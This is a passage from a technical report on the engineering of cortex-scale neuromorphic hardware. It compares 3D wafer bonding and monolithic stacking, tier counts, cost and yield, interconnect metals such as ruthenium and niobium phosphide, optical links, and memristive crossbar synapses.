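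Factories can also bond single dies onto a wafer. This lets them test the dies first and throw away the bad ones, and the dies don't need to be the same size as those underneath. But a machine has to place each die separately, which is slower and less accurate. The French research institute CEA-Leti (2026) reported a pitch of one micrometre for this method, also in May. That gives a million contacts per square millimetre, about half the axon density.

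Commercial logic is much further behind. TSMC's 4.5 micrometres gives about 49,000 contacts per square millimetre, a fortieth of the axon density and at most a five-hundredth of what imec and EV Group showed. (Makers of image sensors already bond wafers at finer pitches than TSMC's, but their chips are only two or three tiers high.)

The target of two million contacts assumes that each axon needs its own. Axons could instead share contacts by sending 32-bit addresses, as in existing neuromorphic systems. Two million axons that each fire ten times a second would then send 640 million bits a second, which one contact running at a billion bits a second could carry. Even if all the axons fired together and every pulse had to arrive within 0.1 milliseconds, 640 contacts would be enough. TSMC's planned pitch is therefore more than enough for a stack that shares its wires, and finer pitches matter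 mainly for hardware that gives every axon its own wire.

### Building each tier on the last

Monolithic 3D integration avoids having to align two wafers. The factory covers a finished tier with insulator, polishes it flat, deposits a thin film of semiconductor, and makes transistors in the film. Lithography machines align each new layer to the one below within a few nanometres, so the vias can be as close together as ordinary wires. At the simplified chip's average wire pitch of 100 nanometres, 100 million vias would fit in a square millimetre.

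| Method | Pitch | Contacts per mm² | Compared with 2 million axons | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder, from Semiconductor Engineering | 50 µm | 400 | 1/5,000 | in use |
| Hybrid bonding, TSMC's A14 | 4.5 µm | about 49,000 | 1/40 | production planned for 2028 |
| Hybrid bonding of dies, CEA-Leti | 1 µm | 1 million | 1/2 | laboratory |
| Hybrid bonding of wafers, imec | 0.2 µm | 25 to 29 million | 12 to 14 times | laboratory |
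| Monolithic vias at an assumed wire pitch | 0.1 µm | 100 million | 50 times | depends on the process |

The most complete example so far comes from SkyWater, an American foundry (a company that makes chips to other people's designs). Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes it as the first monolithic 3D chip from a foundry to combine memory and logic. IEDM is the International Electron Devices Meeting, an annual conference where chipmakers and universities announce new devices. The chip has silicon transistors at the bottom, with resistive memory, which stores data as electrical resistance, and carbon nanotube transistors above them. SkyWater kept every step after the silicon tier at or below 415 °C.

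The team compared it with a flat chip with the same area and delay, which used silicon transistors and resistive memory but no nanotubes. The stacked chip read its memory four times as fast and did four times as much computation. The gain seems to come from moving the transistors that select memory cells. In the flat chip, each cell needs a silicon transistor to select it, which takes up the area under the memory. The stacked chip puts those transistors in the nanotube tier, which leaves room in the silicon for many more sense amplifiers, the circuits that detect the cells' faint signals, so it can read more cells at once.

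The university press releases claim larger gains than this measurement showed. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* says the chip beats flat ones by roughly an order of magnitude "in hardware tests and simulations". The hardware tests showed a fourfold gain, while simulations of taller chips that nobody has built showed a twelvefold gain. The release also describes a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy-delay product, but this is a projection rather than a result. Energy-delay product is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes, so a chip could reach 1,000 by being about 32 times better at each.

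The fourfold gain is still meaningful because the chip was made on a commercial production line. SkyWater used 90- and 130-nanometre processes on 200-millimetre wafers, with equipment from around the early 2000s, so the chip doesn't compete with a current AI accelerator. It has two tiers of transistors and one kind of memory. Going from two tiers to 80 would be a bigger step than going from a flat chip to this one.

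*2026 International Electron Devices Meeting* (2026), the call for papers for the next IEDM on 12 to 16 December 2026, lists monolithic 3D integration and transistors that can sit among the metal layers as new or growing topics. The TSMC paper announced for that meeting describes a finer flat process and the 4.5-micrometre bond, but it doesn't change the prospects for tall stacks.

### What the lower tiers can survive

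SkyWater's limit of 415 °C is an example of a thermal budget, which is how hot finished layers can get, and for how long, without damage while the factory adds new ones. Conventional silicon transistors need brief heating to around 1,000 °C to repair the crystal and move added atoms into their proper places. Copper wires and the soft insulators between them start to degrade above roughly 400 °C. On a flat chip this is not a problem because the transistors are made before the wires, but in a stack the second tier of transistors has to be made on top of finished wires.

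The time limit gets stricter as the stack grows. If each tier spends two hours near the temperature limit, the lowest tier of an 80-tier stack goes through 158 hours of heating after it is finished. A process that is safe for two tiers might therefore ruin the bottom of a tall stack. Bonding largely avoids this, since each wafer goes through its hot steps separately. According to Electronics World, researchers have made hybrid bonds with heating to only 100 °C, which would also suit materials that can't withstand even 400 °C.

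Silicon deposited at low temperature isn't a single crystal, and its transistors are slow. Chipmakers can instead transfer a thin sheet of crystalline silicon from another wafer, but they still have to turn it into transistors without overheating the layers below. IBM has worked on making the lower transistor withstand more heat. Highlights from the VLSI Symposium (2026) describe a silicon-germanium device designed for high temperatures, with a silicon transistor built on top of it.

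The same list includes an Intel circuit that stacks one transistor on another at a gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring switches) of 45 nanometres. *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits* (Wang, 2026) reports 42 nanometres for Samsung. *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors* (Jacobs) describes IBM's version, which bonds two transistors together and could fit nearly 100 billion on a chip the size of a fingernail. All three companies stack transistors to save area, and all stop at two levels. Their designs put both transistors underneath the metal layers, so they roughly double the number of switches without adding a second set of wires between them, which would be more useful for cortical wiring than the extra switches.

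Adding whole tiers with their own wires requires a semiconductor that works well when deposited at low temperature. Researchers have concentrated on carbon nanotubes, metal oxides and films a few atoms thick.

**Carbon nanotubes** are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide. Factories can grow them at high temperature elsewhere and then spread them on the wafer from a liquid at room temperature, so they suit a limited thermal budget. Charge moves through them quickly. But about a third of nanotubes, as grown, behave like metals and can't be switched off. If purification leaves one metallic tube in 10,000 and each transistor contains ten tubes, about one transistor in a thousand leaks, or a million on a chip with a billion transistors. Designers can arrange circuits so that many of these faults do no harm. Nanotubes also need to lie parallel and evenly spaced, and n-type versions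 (explained below) tend to drift. The SkyWater chip shows that a foundry can work with nanotubes at the larger dimensions of older chips, but not that they can replace silicon in dense, leading-edge logic.

**Oxide semiconductors**, such as compounds of indium, gallium and zinc, already switch the pixels in many screens. They can be deposited at low temperatures, and transistors made from them leak very little current. But only one of the two transistor types that digital logic pairs together works well in oxides. An n-type transistor carries current with electrons, and a p-type carries it with the gaps electrons leave behind. One of the pair is always off, so a gate at rest uses almost no power. Semiconductor Engineering calls n-type oxides promising and p-type ones poor, which is still broadly true. Logic made only from n-type transistors draws current even when idle, and a thick stack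 can tolerate little waste heat, as a later section discusses.

Memory can work with n-type transistors alone, so oxides have a more immediate use there. Semiconductor Engineering's *Channel-Last GAA NS Oxide FET (Stanford, TSMC, ETH Zurich et al.)* describes an oxide transistor for stacking that is built in the reverse of the usual order, which avoids depositing insulator onto the delicate oxide. Oxide transistors can also be unstable. Factories commonly finish a wafer by heating it in a gas that contains hydrogen, which heals defects in silicon but can change the voltage at which an oxide transistor switches. A talk by Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the conference session *Oxide TFT (3)*, covers hydrogen-resistant indium oxide at 400 °C, so researchers are evidently still working on the problem.

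**Atomically thin semiconductors** are crystals about three atoms thick. A transistor's gate controls such a thin channel very well, and some of these materials make good n-type transistors while others make good p-type ones. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML made both types at a 50-nanometre pitch on a 300-millimetre wafer in June 2026, and that 94% of the devices worked. That yield is impressive for the material but far too low for circuits. If faults are independent, 88% of two-transistor logic gates would work, but only about one in 500 blocks of 100 transistors would. The best films also grow at temperatures well above the thermal budget, so factories have to grow them elsewhere and transfer them intact.

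### Why flash memory can be so tall

Flash makers already seem able to stack enough layers. Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’* reports that Micron plans to start volume production of a flash chip with more than 400 layers in the second half of 2027. That is several times the number of tiers cortical wiring would need.

A flash layer is much simpler than a tier, however. The factory deposits two kinds of film in turn, hundreds of times, without patterning them. One exposure then defines an array of holes, and a long etch cuts them through the stack. The factory lines each hole with films that trap charge and a thin tube of silicon, and replaces one of the two original films with metal. A memory cell forms wherever a metal sheet surrounds a tube, so one hole through 400 layers produces 400 cells. Extra layers add deposition and etching time but hardly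 any lithography.

The depth of the etch is also limited. A hole 100 nanometres wide through a 15-micrometre stack would be 150 times as deep as it is wide, and the etching gas doesn't easily reach the bottom evenly. Makers commonly build the stack in two or three sections, etching each separately and lining up the holes. Even so, they need only a few critical exposures for hundreds of layers, whereas the simplified chip needs at least 15 for each set of 15 metal layers.

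Manufacturers cannot build logic this way because a hole through the whole stack gives every layer the same pattern. A processor needs different connections at different points, two polarities of transistor, and wires running in both directions at every tier. The flash cells in one hole are also connected in series, and the chip reads them one at a time, which is why flash has so little fan-out. Flash makers put the control logic in a single tier of ordinary silicon, either under the memory or on a separate wafer bonded to it.

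Memory with better access might still use a similar method. Nagare Labs, an American start-up, plans to deposit memory on top of an AI accelerator and pattern several layers with each exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger-backed Nagare Labs’ capacitorless Z2RAM promises SRAM speed with DRAM density* reports that the company is aiming for over 100 layers with hundreds of thousands of vertical connections. The first generation is supposed to have six layers, and most of the performance figures are the company's own projections. Hundreds of thousands of connections on a whole chip would also be fewer than the number of axons crossing one square millimetre of cortex.

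The prospects may be better for neocortex-like hardware, which would not need a particular person's connections printed into the chip. The useful product would be a regular grid, identical everywhere, in which stored values decide which connections are active, and the flash method is good at making regular grids. But programmable connections take space. At a workshop that Semiconductor Engineering covered, imec's Jan Genoe estimated that in networks of more than about a hundred neurons, the parts that make the wiring adjustable could take up most of the area, transistors and power. He proposed putting thin-film transistors among the existing metal layers, each sized to match the wires around it. With thousands of possible targets per neuron, this switching would probably determine how many tiers the machine needs, and the estimate of 80 to 160, which counts only wire, would be too low.

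### How many tiers, and what would they cost?

Matching the cortex's thickness serves no purpose in itself, because chip wires are finer than axons and the same amount of wire fits in a thinner stack. Eighty tiers, each five micrometres thick, would hold as much wire in 0.4 millimetres as the cortex does in three. If the tiers were only half-filled, it would take 160 of them, with a total thickness of 0.8 millimetres. A stack as thick as the cortex would need 300 tiers of ten micrometres each, or 3,000 of one micrometre.

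Some of these tiers could contain only metal. Leighton and Rosenberg showed that a layout gains most of the benefit of moderate height even with all its units on one layer, which suggests that designers wouldn't need transistors on every tier. But long branching wires need amplifiers along the way, and amplifiers require transistors. Hundreds of metal layers under tension can also bend a wafer so much that the lithography machine can't focus on it.

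The cortex has about the same area as three 300-millimetre wafers, so 80 to 160 tiers would take 240 to 480 processed wafers. Foundries don't publish prices, but at an assumed $20,000 per leading-edge wafer, the silicon would cost roughly $5 million to $10 million. A stack as thick as the cortex would take 900 to 9,000 wafers and cost $18 million to $180 million. Bonding, thinning, testing and rejects could easily double these figures.

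For comparison, storing the synapses of a human cortex in ordinary AI accelerators would take 450 to 1,500 of them, or about $14 million to $60 million at an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 each. That price includes a profit margin and a good deal of packaged memory, so the comparison isn't like-for-like. Still, the price of wafers doesn't look like the main obstacle to cortex-like hardware, since a company that could build the stack reliably could probably afford to build it.

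Manufacturing time may be a worse problem, because monolithic tiers have to be built one after another. A complete leading-edge wafer typically spends a few months in the factory. Even if each tier took only three weeks, 80 tiers would take more than four and a half years and 160 would take over nine. An error near the end would waste all that time, and engineers would wait years to learn whether a change to the process had worked.

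Wafers that will be bonded together can first be processed in parallel. Joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on, would produce a stack of 128 wafers in seven rounds. This is a strong argument for bonding very tall stacks rather than building them monolithically, even though monolithic vias are denser. A likely compromise is to build a few monolithic tiers on each wafer and then bond the wafers. With four tiers per wafer, a stack of 128 tiers would take five rounds of bonding.

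### What happens to yield?

If each tier works 99% of the time, a stack of 100 tiers works only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A stack of 160 works 20% of the time, and a stack of 300 works 5% of the time.

The 37% figure is too high for all but small chips. At the 0.1 faults per square centimetre assumed earlier, a tier reaches 99% yield only if it measures no more than about three millimetres on a side. A hundred tiers of that size contain ten square centimetres of circuitry and one fault on average, so the stack has the same yield as a flat chip of ten square centimetres. For an accelerator-sized die of eight square centimetres, the chance that all 100 tiers are perfect is *e*^(−80). Stacking leaves the number of faults in a given area of circuitry unchanged, but it makes each fault waste more good circuitry and adds the risk of a failed joint.

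Testing before assembly removes much of this loss. A factory that bonds individual dies can test them first and discard the bad ones, so only the joints can fail. When it bonds whole wafers, some good dies inevitably land on bad ones. But bonding individual dies leaves the connections farther apart than bonding wafers does. Even with tested dies, if each joint succeeds 99% of the time, only 37% of 100-layer stacks will work. Memory makers already face this problem with much shorter stacks. Some reportedly plan to use fewer layers in high-bandwidth memory to improve yield, according to Tom's Hardware.

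Spare tiers can greatly increase the yield. Suppose the factory builds 103 tiers, of which any 100 are enough. If each tier has a 99% chance of working, the chance that no more than three fail is 98%, so 3% more material raises the yield from 37% to 98%. This works only if signals and power can still pass through a bad tier to its neighbours.

For hardware the size of the cortex, it makes more sense to switch off small faulty areas than whole tiers. Eighty tiers of 2,000 square centimetres would have about 16,000 faults, but if each fault disables one square millimetre, the machine loses 0.1% of its circuitry. With a hundred times as many faults, which might be realistic for new materials, it would lose about a tenth. Losing a tenth of its parts at random would make an ordinary processor useless, but a large neural network that learns around the gaps might work almost as well. The brain works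 despite having unreliable synapses, which is some evidence for this. The usual yield argument against tall stacks is therefore much weaker for this kind of hardware than for conventional logic.

Some faults affect a wide area. A short circuit between power lines can do so unless fuses or switches isolate it. In bonding, a dust particle a micrometre across can hold two full-thickness wafers apart over a patch up to a centimetre wide. One such patch in every bond would break only about 0.1% of the contacts at that level. But in a stack of 80 single-tier wafers, each vertical column passes through 79 bonds, so about 8% of columns would have a break somewhere. Signals would have to be rerouted through neighbouring columns, which would need spare contacts. There would be enough spares at a contact pitch of 200 nanometres, which provides more than ten contacts for every axon, but none at a pitch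 of one micrometre.

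## What would carry the signals: new metals, or light?

A contact between two bonded tiers is at most a few micrometres long. The wires on each tier may have to run for millimetres, and wires that copy the cortex's long-range fibres may have to run for ten centimetres or more. Over those distances, a thin wire's resistance starts to matter. Researchers are working on metals that conduct better than copper in very thin wires, and on replacing the longest wires with channels that carry light.

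### Why thin wires are slow

The resistance of a wire is *R* = *ρL*/*A*, where *L* is its length, *A* is its cross-sectional area and *ρ* is the resistivity of the material. Bulk copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 microohm-centimetres (µΩ·cm). A wire also has capacitance, *C*, so charge has to flow in along its whole length before the voltage at the far end rises. The resulting delay is roughly *RC*/2. Both *R* and *C* are proportional to length, so a wire twice as long has four times the delay.

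A copper wire on the simplified chip, with its pitch of 100 nanometres, might be 50 nanometres wide and 100 tall. At that size its resistivity is perhaps 3.5 µΩ·cm, which gives a resistance of seven ohms per micrometre. Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre almost regardless of their size, because thinner wires also sit closer together. The delay is therefore about 0.7 nanoseconds for one millimetre, 70 nanoseconds for a centimetre, and seven microseconds for ten centimetres.

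An axon regenerates its signal along the way, so its delay grows in proportion to its length, not to the square of its length. When the voltage across its membrane rises, channels in the membrane open and let sodium ions in, which restores the pulse to full height and opens the channels a little further along. Chip designers get the same benefit by inserting amplifiers, called repeaters, along a wire. But textbooks give a speed of only a few tenths of a metre per second for thin, uninsulated axons, or about three milliseconds per millimetre. The copper wire is about four million times faster over a millimetre, and even without repeaters it would be slower than the axon only over distances beyond about four kilometres.

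On a rough estimate, a metal wire uses about as little energy as an axon to carry a signal. Charging and discharging a wire once takes an energy of *CV*², where *V* is the voltage. At 0.7 volts, that is 0.1 picojoules per millimetre. An axon 0.36 micrometres across, the average estimated earlier, has over 50 times the wire's capacitance. But its pulse is only about a tenth of a volt, so the same formula gives 0.11 picojoules per millimetre. Pumping the ions back out probably takes somewhat more energy than that.

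At four kilometres per cubic millimetre, the human cortex has about 2.4 million kilometres of axon. Sending one pulse a second along the same length of metal would take about a quarter of a watt. Amplifiers, synapses and leakage would add to this, possibly a lot, but the wires alone wouldn't stop hardware running at the brain's speed from using as little energy as the brain.

Shared wires need shorter delays. A link that carries a billion bits a second needs a delay of about a nanosecond or less, which limits this copper wire to little more than a millimetre. Longer links need repeaters or thicker metal. A wire ten times as wide and tall has a hundredth of the resistance, so it can be ten times as long for the same delay.

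### What goes wrong with copper

Electrons in copper travel an average of about 39 nanometres between collisions, according to *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* (2020). In a narrower wire, they also collide with the wire's surfaces and the boundaries between its crystal grains, which raises the resistivity. The increase is roughly proportional to *ρ*₀*λ*/*d*, where *ρ*₀ is the bulk resistivity, *λ* is the average distance between collisions and *d* is the width of the wire or the size of its grains. A metal with a higher *ρ*₀ than copper can therefore conduct better than copper in thin wires if its *λ* is short enough.

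Copper wires also need a lining to stop copper atoms from leaching out and damaging the silicon (C&EN, *Ruthenium could rewire computer chips*, 2018). The lining doesn't get thinner as the wire shrinks (大原, *銅配線はなぜ限界なのか?*, 2026, reporting on an IBM lecture). *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020) assumes 2.3 nanometres of lining on each side of a copper wire and 3 nanometres underneath. That leaves 88% of the cross-section for copper in the wire above, but only 46% in a wire 10 nanometres wide and 20 tall. Thin copper wires also wear out because a strong current gradually pushes atoms out of place, a process called electromigration.

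*Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) puts the critical point for copper at a pitch of about 30 nanometres. Much coarser copper wires can already match the cortex's density of axons, so the main benefit of better metals would be finer wires, which could reduce the number of layers.

### Metals that might replace it

**Ruthenium** has more than four times copper's resistivity in bulk, but it needs almost no lining and its atoms are harder to dislodge. In 2018, C&EN reported that imec had made ruthenium wires eight nanometres wide with half the resistance of comparable lined copper.

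*MP16/18 Integration in Ru Semi-Damascene* (Delie, Decoster and colleagues, 2025) reports an average resistance of 656 ohms per micrometre at a pitch of 16 nanometres, with a yield of 40% across a 300-millimetre wafer. At 18 nanometres, the resistance fell to 524 ohms per micrometre and the yield was above 80%. Taller wires have lower resistance. *Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal* (2025) reports about 240 ohms per micrometre at 18 nanometres, for wires six times as tall as they are wide. If the width of each wire is half the pitch, the resistivity is about 12 µΩ·cm. However, only 30% of these structures passed a test for leakage between neighbouring wires.

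Samsung and two universities have since improved ruthenium itself by adding about five carbon atoms per thousand ruthenium atoms, according to Centrum.cz's *Samsung vykoumal, jak zrychlit AI čipy o desítky procent*. During heating, the carbon moves to the grain boundaries and makes room for the ruthenium atoms to rearrange, so nearly all the grains end up facing the same way. This lowered the resistivity of an eight-nanometre film by 29%, and the resistance of very fine wires by 45%, compared with ordinary ruthenium.

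Ruthenium is already in production as part of the lining around copper wires. In a release republished by TechPowerUp, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials claims that this lowers resistance by up to 25%, and says it began shipping the equipment for 3-nanometre processes. Solid ruthenium wires seem less advanced. Semiconductor Engineering's *Interconnects approach tipping point* describes TSMC, Intel, IBM and Samsung as still working on how to fit them into their processes.

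**Molybdenum** has about three times copper's bulk resistivity, and Micron already uses it in mass-produced flash memory, according to company statements in Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research ushers in new era of semiconductor metallisation*. Some advanced logic factories have also started to adopt it.

**Topological semimetals** are much less mature. Part of the current in these materials flows along the surface, where an electron's direction of travel depends on its spin (a magnetic property), so ordinary defects can't easily turn the electron back. As the wire gets thinner, the surface makes up a larger share of it, so the resistivity can fall.

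The niobium phosphide films that Stanford researchers reported in *Science* in January 2025 are the best-known example. The preprint, *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal* (Khan, Ramdas and colleagues, 2024), gives a resistivity of about 34 µΩ·cm for a film 1.5 nanometres thick, compared with about 100 for ordinary metals of similar thickness. That figure excludes the contribution of the four nanometres of niobium on which the film grew. With the niobium included, the resistivity was about 51. The researchers deposited the film at 400 °C, which finished copper wiring can survive. The film is mostly non-crystalline, and Khan and colleagues consider it partly an open question why its surface conducts.

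In November 2026, a Stanford-led team reported cutting such films into ribbons five to six nanometres wide (IT-Online, *Nanoscale wires could make computer chips more efficient*, 2026). The ribbons had a resistivity of 18 ± 4.1 µΩ·cm (iXBT, *Учёные создали проводники из фосфида ниобия шириной всего 6 нм*, 2026). They carried over 400 million amperes per square centimetre before failing, about four times the figure for copper, although the team hadn't yet tested electromigration separately. The ribbons still need a sapphire base and a layer of niobium. They are also so thin that their resistance is high despite their low resistivity. With a cross-section of nine square nanometres, a ribbon has a resistance of about 20,000 ohms per micrometre, 30 times that of imec's finest ruthenium lines.

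Niobium arsenide has an even lower resistivity. *Surface-dominant transport in Weyl semimetal NbAs nanowires for next-generation interconnects* (2025) reports about 8.1 µΩ·cm in a nanowire, compared with at least 49 µΩ·cm in bulk crystals. The calculation takes the wire diameter from either the mould's nominal pore size or low-magnification images. Because the calculated resistivity depends on the square of the diameter, a 20% error in the diameter would change the result by around 40%.

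| Conductor | Sample | Resistivity (µΩ·cm) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | bulk | 1.7 | in production |
| Ruthenium | lines at 18 nm pitch | about 12, inferred from resistance | lining in production, solid wires in development |
| Molybdenum | bulk | about 5 | in production in flash memory |
| Niobium phosphide | film 1.5 nm thick | about 34 | laboratory |
| Niobium phosphide | ribbon about 6 nm wide | 18 | laboratory |
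| Niobium arsenide | nanowire | about 8.1 | laboratory |

Ruthenium seems the most useful of these for neocortex-like hardware. A layer with a pitch of 16 nanometres holds six times as much wire as one with a pitch of 100. If every layer could be that fine, a stack would need 13 to 26 full sets of metal layers instead of 80 to 160. A millimetre of the 656-ohm wire has a delay of 66 nanoseconds, which is far too slow for a fast shared link but over 40,000 times quicker than an axon. But every layer would need the most difficult and expensive kind of patterning, which chipmakers now use only for the lowest few.

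### How light carries a signal

A waveguide is a strip or thread of transparent material inside another material in which light travels faster. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back inside, so it follows the waveguide around bends. Because there is no wire to charge, the energy needed to send a signal depends mostly on the equipment at the two ends and very little on distance.

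Several colours of light can also share one waveguide, each carrying its own data, a technique called wavelength multiplexing. A long-distance telecoms fibre carries tens of trillions of bits a second this way. The 2,000 shared links that could replace the corpus callosum would carry at most 64 trillion bits a second, so a few fibres would be enough.

But optical parts are large. A waveguide can't be much narrower than half the wavelength of the light inside it, and light leaks between waveguides that are too close together. For the infrared light that engineers normally use, silicon waveguides are about half a micrometre wide and need a spacing of a micrometre or more, at least ten times the pitch of the copper wires above. Filters and modulators (which switch the light on and off) are often several micrometres across.

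Converting between electricity and light also takes energy. Optical links on sale today generally need several picojoules per bit. In 2025, a group led from Columbia University reported an 80-channel link that used 0.12 picojoules per bit while carrying a total of 800 billion bits a second. The group made it by joining an optical chip to an electronic one. The energy figure includes the circuits at both ends but not the laser.

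### Three optical designs

In *Three dimensional waveguide-interconnects for scalable integration of photonic neural networks*, Moughames, Porte and colleagues (2020) printed a working block of waveguides by hardening threads of resin 1.2 micrometres thick with a focused laser. The block connects 225 inputs to 529 outputs within a square 0.46 millimetres on a side. Each input splits into nine branches, and each branch into nine more, so every input reaches 81 outputs. The area of this three-dimensional interconnect grows in proportion to the number of channels, whereas on a flat chip it would grow with the square of that number.

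About 9% of the light reached the outputs, and a third of that came out of the central output. Two more rounds of splitting would give a fan-out of 6,561, which is close to the cortex's. But each extra round makes the structure three times as tall, and at the measured losses only about three millionths of the light would reach the outputs. Better materials could probably reduce this loss greatly. Printing is also slow. At the team's speed of 10 millimetres a second, one machine would need more than four days to print four kilometres of waveguide, which is the length of axon in a cubic millimetre of cortex. The block contains no light sources or detectors, and the strength of each connection is fixed when the laser writes it.

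Primavera and Shainline propose giving each artificial neuron its own light source. When the neuron fires, a flash travels along a branching waveguide to a detector at every synapse. Electronic circuits handle everything except this communication. One version uses ordinary semiconductor detectors at room temperature, and the other uses superconducting wires that detect single photons at about four degrees above absolute zero. The superconducting detectors need about a thousandth of the light, but a refrigerator may use 1,000 watts to remove each watt of heat, so the total energy is similar. Each synaptic event would take around one femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule) with perfect optics, or 100 femtojoules if 1% of the energy gets through as light.

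Nobody has built either system. Other groups had made many of the parts, including superconducting detectors with a yield of 99.7%, but they lacked efficient light sources that a factory could put on silicon by the million. Primavera and Shainline calculate that a wafer with a million neurons would need at least five layers of waveguides, and that a machine on the scale of the human cortex would need about 10,000 wafers. Their calculation implies only about 750 connections per neuron, so those wafers would hold around 7.5 trillion synapses, less than a tenth of the human total.

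*Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain* (Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues, 2024) proposes a 3D stack that uses electronics within small circuits of neurons and light between those circuits. It sets out a plan for a prototype and supports it with experiments on separate devices, such as electronic synapses.

### Within a patch of cortex, or between patches?

Yoo and colleagues' division of work between metal and light looks right. Within a patch, an axon makes a synapse about every 7.6 micrometres, and charging a metal wire of that length takes about 0.75 femtojoules. Even a perfect optical link would use slightly more energy, and one with an efficiency of 1% would use over 100 times as much as the wire.

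Size is a bigger problem. Primavera and Shainline hope to shrink each semiconductor synapse to a square 10 micrometres on a side, which would fit 10,000 in a square millimetre. Human cortex has 0.4 to 1.5 billion synapses under each square millimetre of its surface, so matching it would take 40,000 to 150,000 layers of these synapses.

Sending a pulse along ten centimetres of metal wire takes about ten picojoules, and light can easily do it with less. At the brain's signalling rate, though, the saving is tiny. If 200 million such wires replaced the corpus callosum and each carried one pulse a second, they would use about two milliwatts in total.

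Light becomes more attractive if the hardware runs much faster than a brain. Primavera and Shainline aim for 10,000 times faster, which would raise the callosum's power from two milliwatts to 20 watts. The thin copper wire would also be too slow. If a pulse takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres, its sped-up copy would have to cross in one or two microseconds, and the wire takes seven microseconds. Repeaters or thicker wires could fix that within a single stack, but between separate wafers designers would probably choose light, as data centres already do for their longer links.

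## What device could serve as a synapse?

Wires and waveguides deliver a pulse to the right place, but the receiving end also needs a device that stores the connection's strength and scales the pulse by it. Ordinary chips store strengths in digital memory and fetch them to a separate multiplier. A memristive device does both in one small component, which keeps the electrical resistance set by the last writing pulse.

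### How small, how precise and how durable?

A synapse device can be fairly large if the stack is tall. If a single layer held as many devices as the human cortex has synapses, each device would have to fit into a square 26 to 50 nanometres on a side. The wiring already needs 80 tiers, and spreading the devices over all of them would allow squares 230 to 450 nanometres on a side, a size that factories could manage in the early 2000s.

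The other requirements depend on whether the device only stores connection strengths computed beforehand or must also change them as the network learns. Storage alone is easier. *Wafer-scale fabrication of memristive passive crossbar circuits for brain-scale neuromorphic computing* (Choi, Bezugam and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of a network that sorts small pictures of clothing. With 16 levels per device, the network's accuracy was within 0.75 percentage points of its accuracy with unlimited precision.

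Learning needs finer steps, because each example should change a strength only slightly. Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, simulated training on handwritten digits and concluded that a device needs at least 600 levels. They got this figure by dividing the narrowest range of strengths that still worked by a step size chosen in advance. In a separate test, steps about ten times as large raised the error rate only from 2.0% to 2.3%, so the real minimum may be lower. Shao (2023), in slides for MIT's AI hardware programme, asks for about 1,000 levels, switching within nanoseconds and less than a picojoule of energy. Shao says both there and in Shao (2024) that no device has all the desired properties.

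| Property | Storing trained strengths | Learning in place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | 230 to 450 nm on a side | the same | cortical density over 80 tiers |
| Levels | about 16 | 600 to 1,000 | Choi and colleagues; Gokmen and Vlasov; Shao |
| Energy per update | matters little | below 1 pJ | Shao |
| Updates survived | thousands | about 300 million | one a second for ten years (assumed) |
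| Retention | years | years, for memories not in use | assumed |
| Variation | tolerable if each device is tuned separately | all devices must respond alike to the same pulse | tuning takes too long during learning |
| Process temperature | about 400 °C at most | the same | limit of finished copper wiring |

### Multiplying with a grid

Most designs arrange the devices in a crossbar, in which a set of row wires passes over a set of column wires with a device at each crossing. Each device's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, represents the strength of a connection. The device multiplies the voltage across it by its conductance to produce a current (Ohm's law), and each column wire adds the currents from its devices (Kirchhoff's current law).

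Here is a two-by-two example, with conductance in microsiemens (µS) and current in microamperes (µA):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS | 20 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS | 40 µS |
| Current out of the column | 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 µA | 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 µA |

In one step, the grid does four multiplications and two additions, and a 1,000-by-1,000 grid would do a million multiplications. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each connection two devices and subtract one current from the other.

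Reading or writing a single device is harder. Suppose a circuit puts a voltage on row 1, measures column 1 and leaves the other two wires unconnected. Current also flows along a path through the other three devices, which together conduct 9.2 µS, so the 10 µS device appears to conduct 19.2 µS. A 32 by 32 grid has 961 such paths for every device. When writing, the usual scheme puts half of the voltage on the chosen row and half on the chosen column, so every other device on those two wires receives half the voltage and must not respond to it.

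A transistor beside each device solves both problems by disconnecting the devices not in use. *Towards Enabling Distance-Based Memory Addressing* (2026) uses this arrangement because its method needs access to individual columns. But adding the transistor at least doubles the area of a cell, and every tier then needs transistors. Another remedy is a device that conducts in only one direction, which blocks the detour because the current would have to cross one of the three devices backwards. *Hybrid ferroelectric-ionic memristive in-memory computing platform* describes such a device. Unlike many of the best-performing memristive devices, it is made from standard chip materials.

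Resistance in the wires limits the size of the grid. At a pitch of 100 nanometres, the copper wire from the previous section has 0.7 ohms between crossings. If every device conducts 50 µS, the far end of a row of 100 devices gets about 15% less voltage than the near end, and hardly any voltage reaches the end of a row of 1,000. At the 0.1 µS that Shao recommends, a row of 1,000 loses only about 3%. But a row of 9,300, the average number of synapses per neuron in the human fragment, would still lose over 80%, so even with ideal devices, each neuron's synapses would have to be split among several smaller grids. Finer wires make the problem worse, and imec's ruthenium lines at a 16-nanometre pitch have 15 times as much resistance per crossing.

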